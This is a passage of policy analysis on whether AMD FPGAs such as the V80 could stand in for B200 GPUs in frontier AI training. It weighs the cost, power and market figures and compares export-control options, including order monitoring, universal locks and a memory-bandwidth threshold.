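The small size of the FPGA market would be the first obstacle to training a frontier model on FPGAs. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 B200s would take about 690,000 V80 cards. At list price, the cards would cost $6.6 billion, compared with about $350 million for the GPUs, and they would draw 131 megawatts instead of 10. The order would exceed the 2024 revenue of AMD's embedded segment by more than 80%. If the segment had sold only V80s that year, it would have shipped roughly 380,000, equal in arithmetic throughput to about 5,500 B200s.

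AMD would notice any order that large. A regulator could watch for large purchases in the sales records that AMD and its distributors already keep, and leave every other customer alone. A universal lock would impose delays and a loss of secrecy on makers of radars, scanners and base stations to stop a project that is extremely expensive and hard to hide. Few people would attempt such a project while GPUs remain easy to buy or smuggle.

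The price comparison matters much less if governments control AI chips tightly. An evader who could not get AI chips might accept FPGAs at a cost 19 times higher. If demand grew, AMD and Altera could also order more wafers and add more arithmetic blocks or faster memory to each device. They could sell chips much faster than the V80 without any new control applying, as long as the chips stayed just below the thresholds in the export rules. A TPP limit of 1,600 allows an FPGA three times as fast as the V80.

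Better methods would also narrow the gap. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then in about six years a V80 could do what takes a B200 now. A rule meant to keep a specific dangerous ability out of reach for decades would eventually have to cover ordinary FPGAs and many other chips not now considered AI hardware. Running existing models is a more immediate concern, because FPGAs are at the least disadvantage there and a few cards are enough.

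A regulator who expects such a future would need to act before it arrives, because FPGAs often stay in service for 15 years or more. If locked devices replaced a fifteenth of the stock each year, half of all FPGAs would still be unlocked seven and a half years after the rule began.

On present figures, the case against a universal lock is stronger. The devices that worry regulators are a small, recognisable part of the market, and the controls could start with them. Memory bandwidth would be a better threshold than TPP because it is a fixed property of the device and limits how fast an FPGA can run a language model. A threshold of 400 gigabytes per second would include the V80 and the chip in Amazon's F2, but exclude nearly every FPGA in a car, a missile or a base station. Someone could still evade the controls by combining many smaller devices, but they would need far more boards, and the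 links between them would take away much of their speed.
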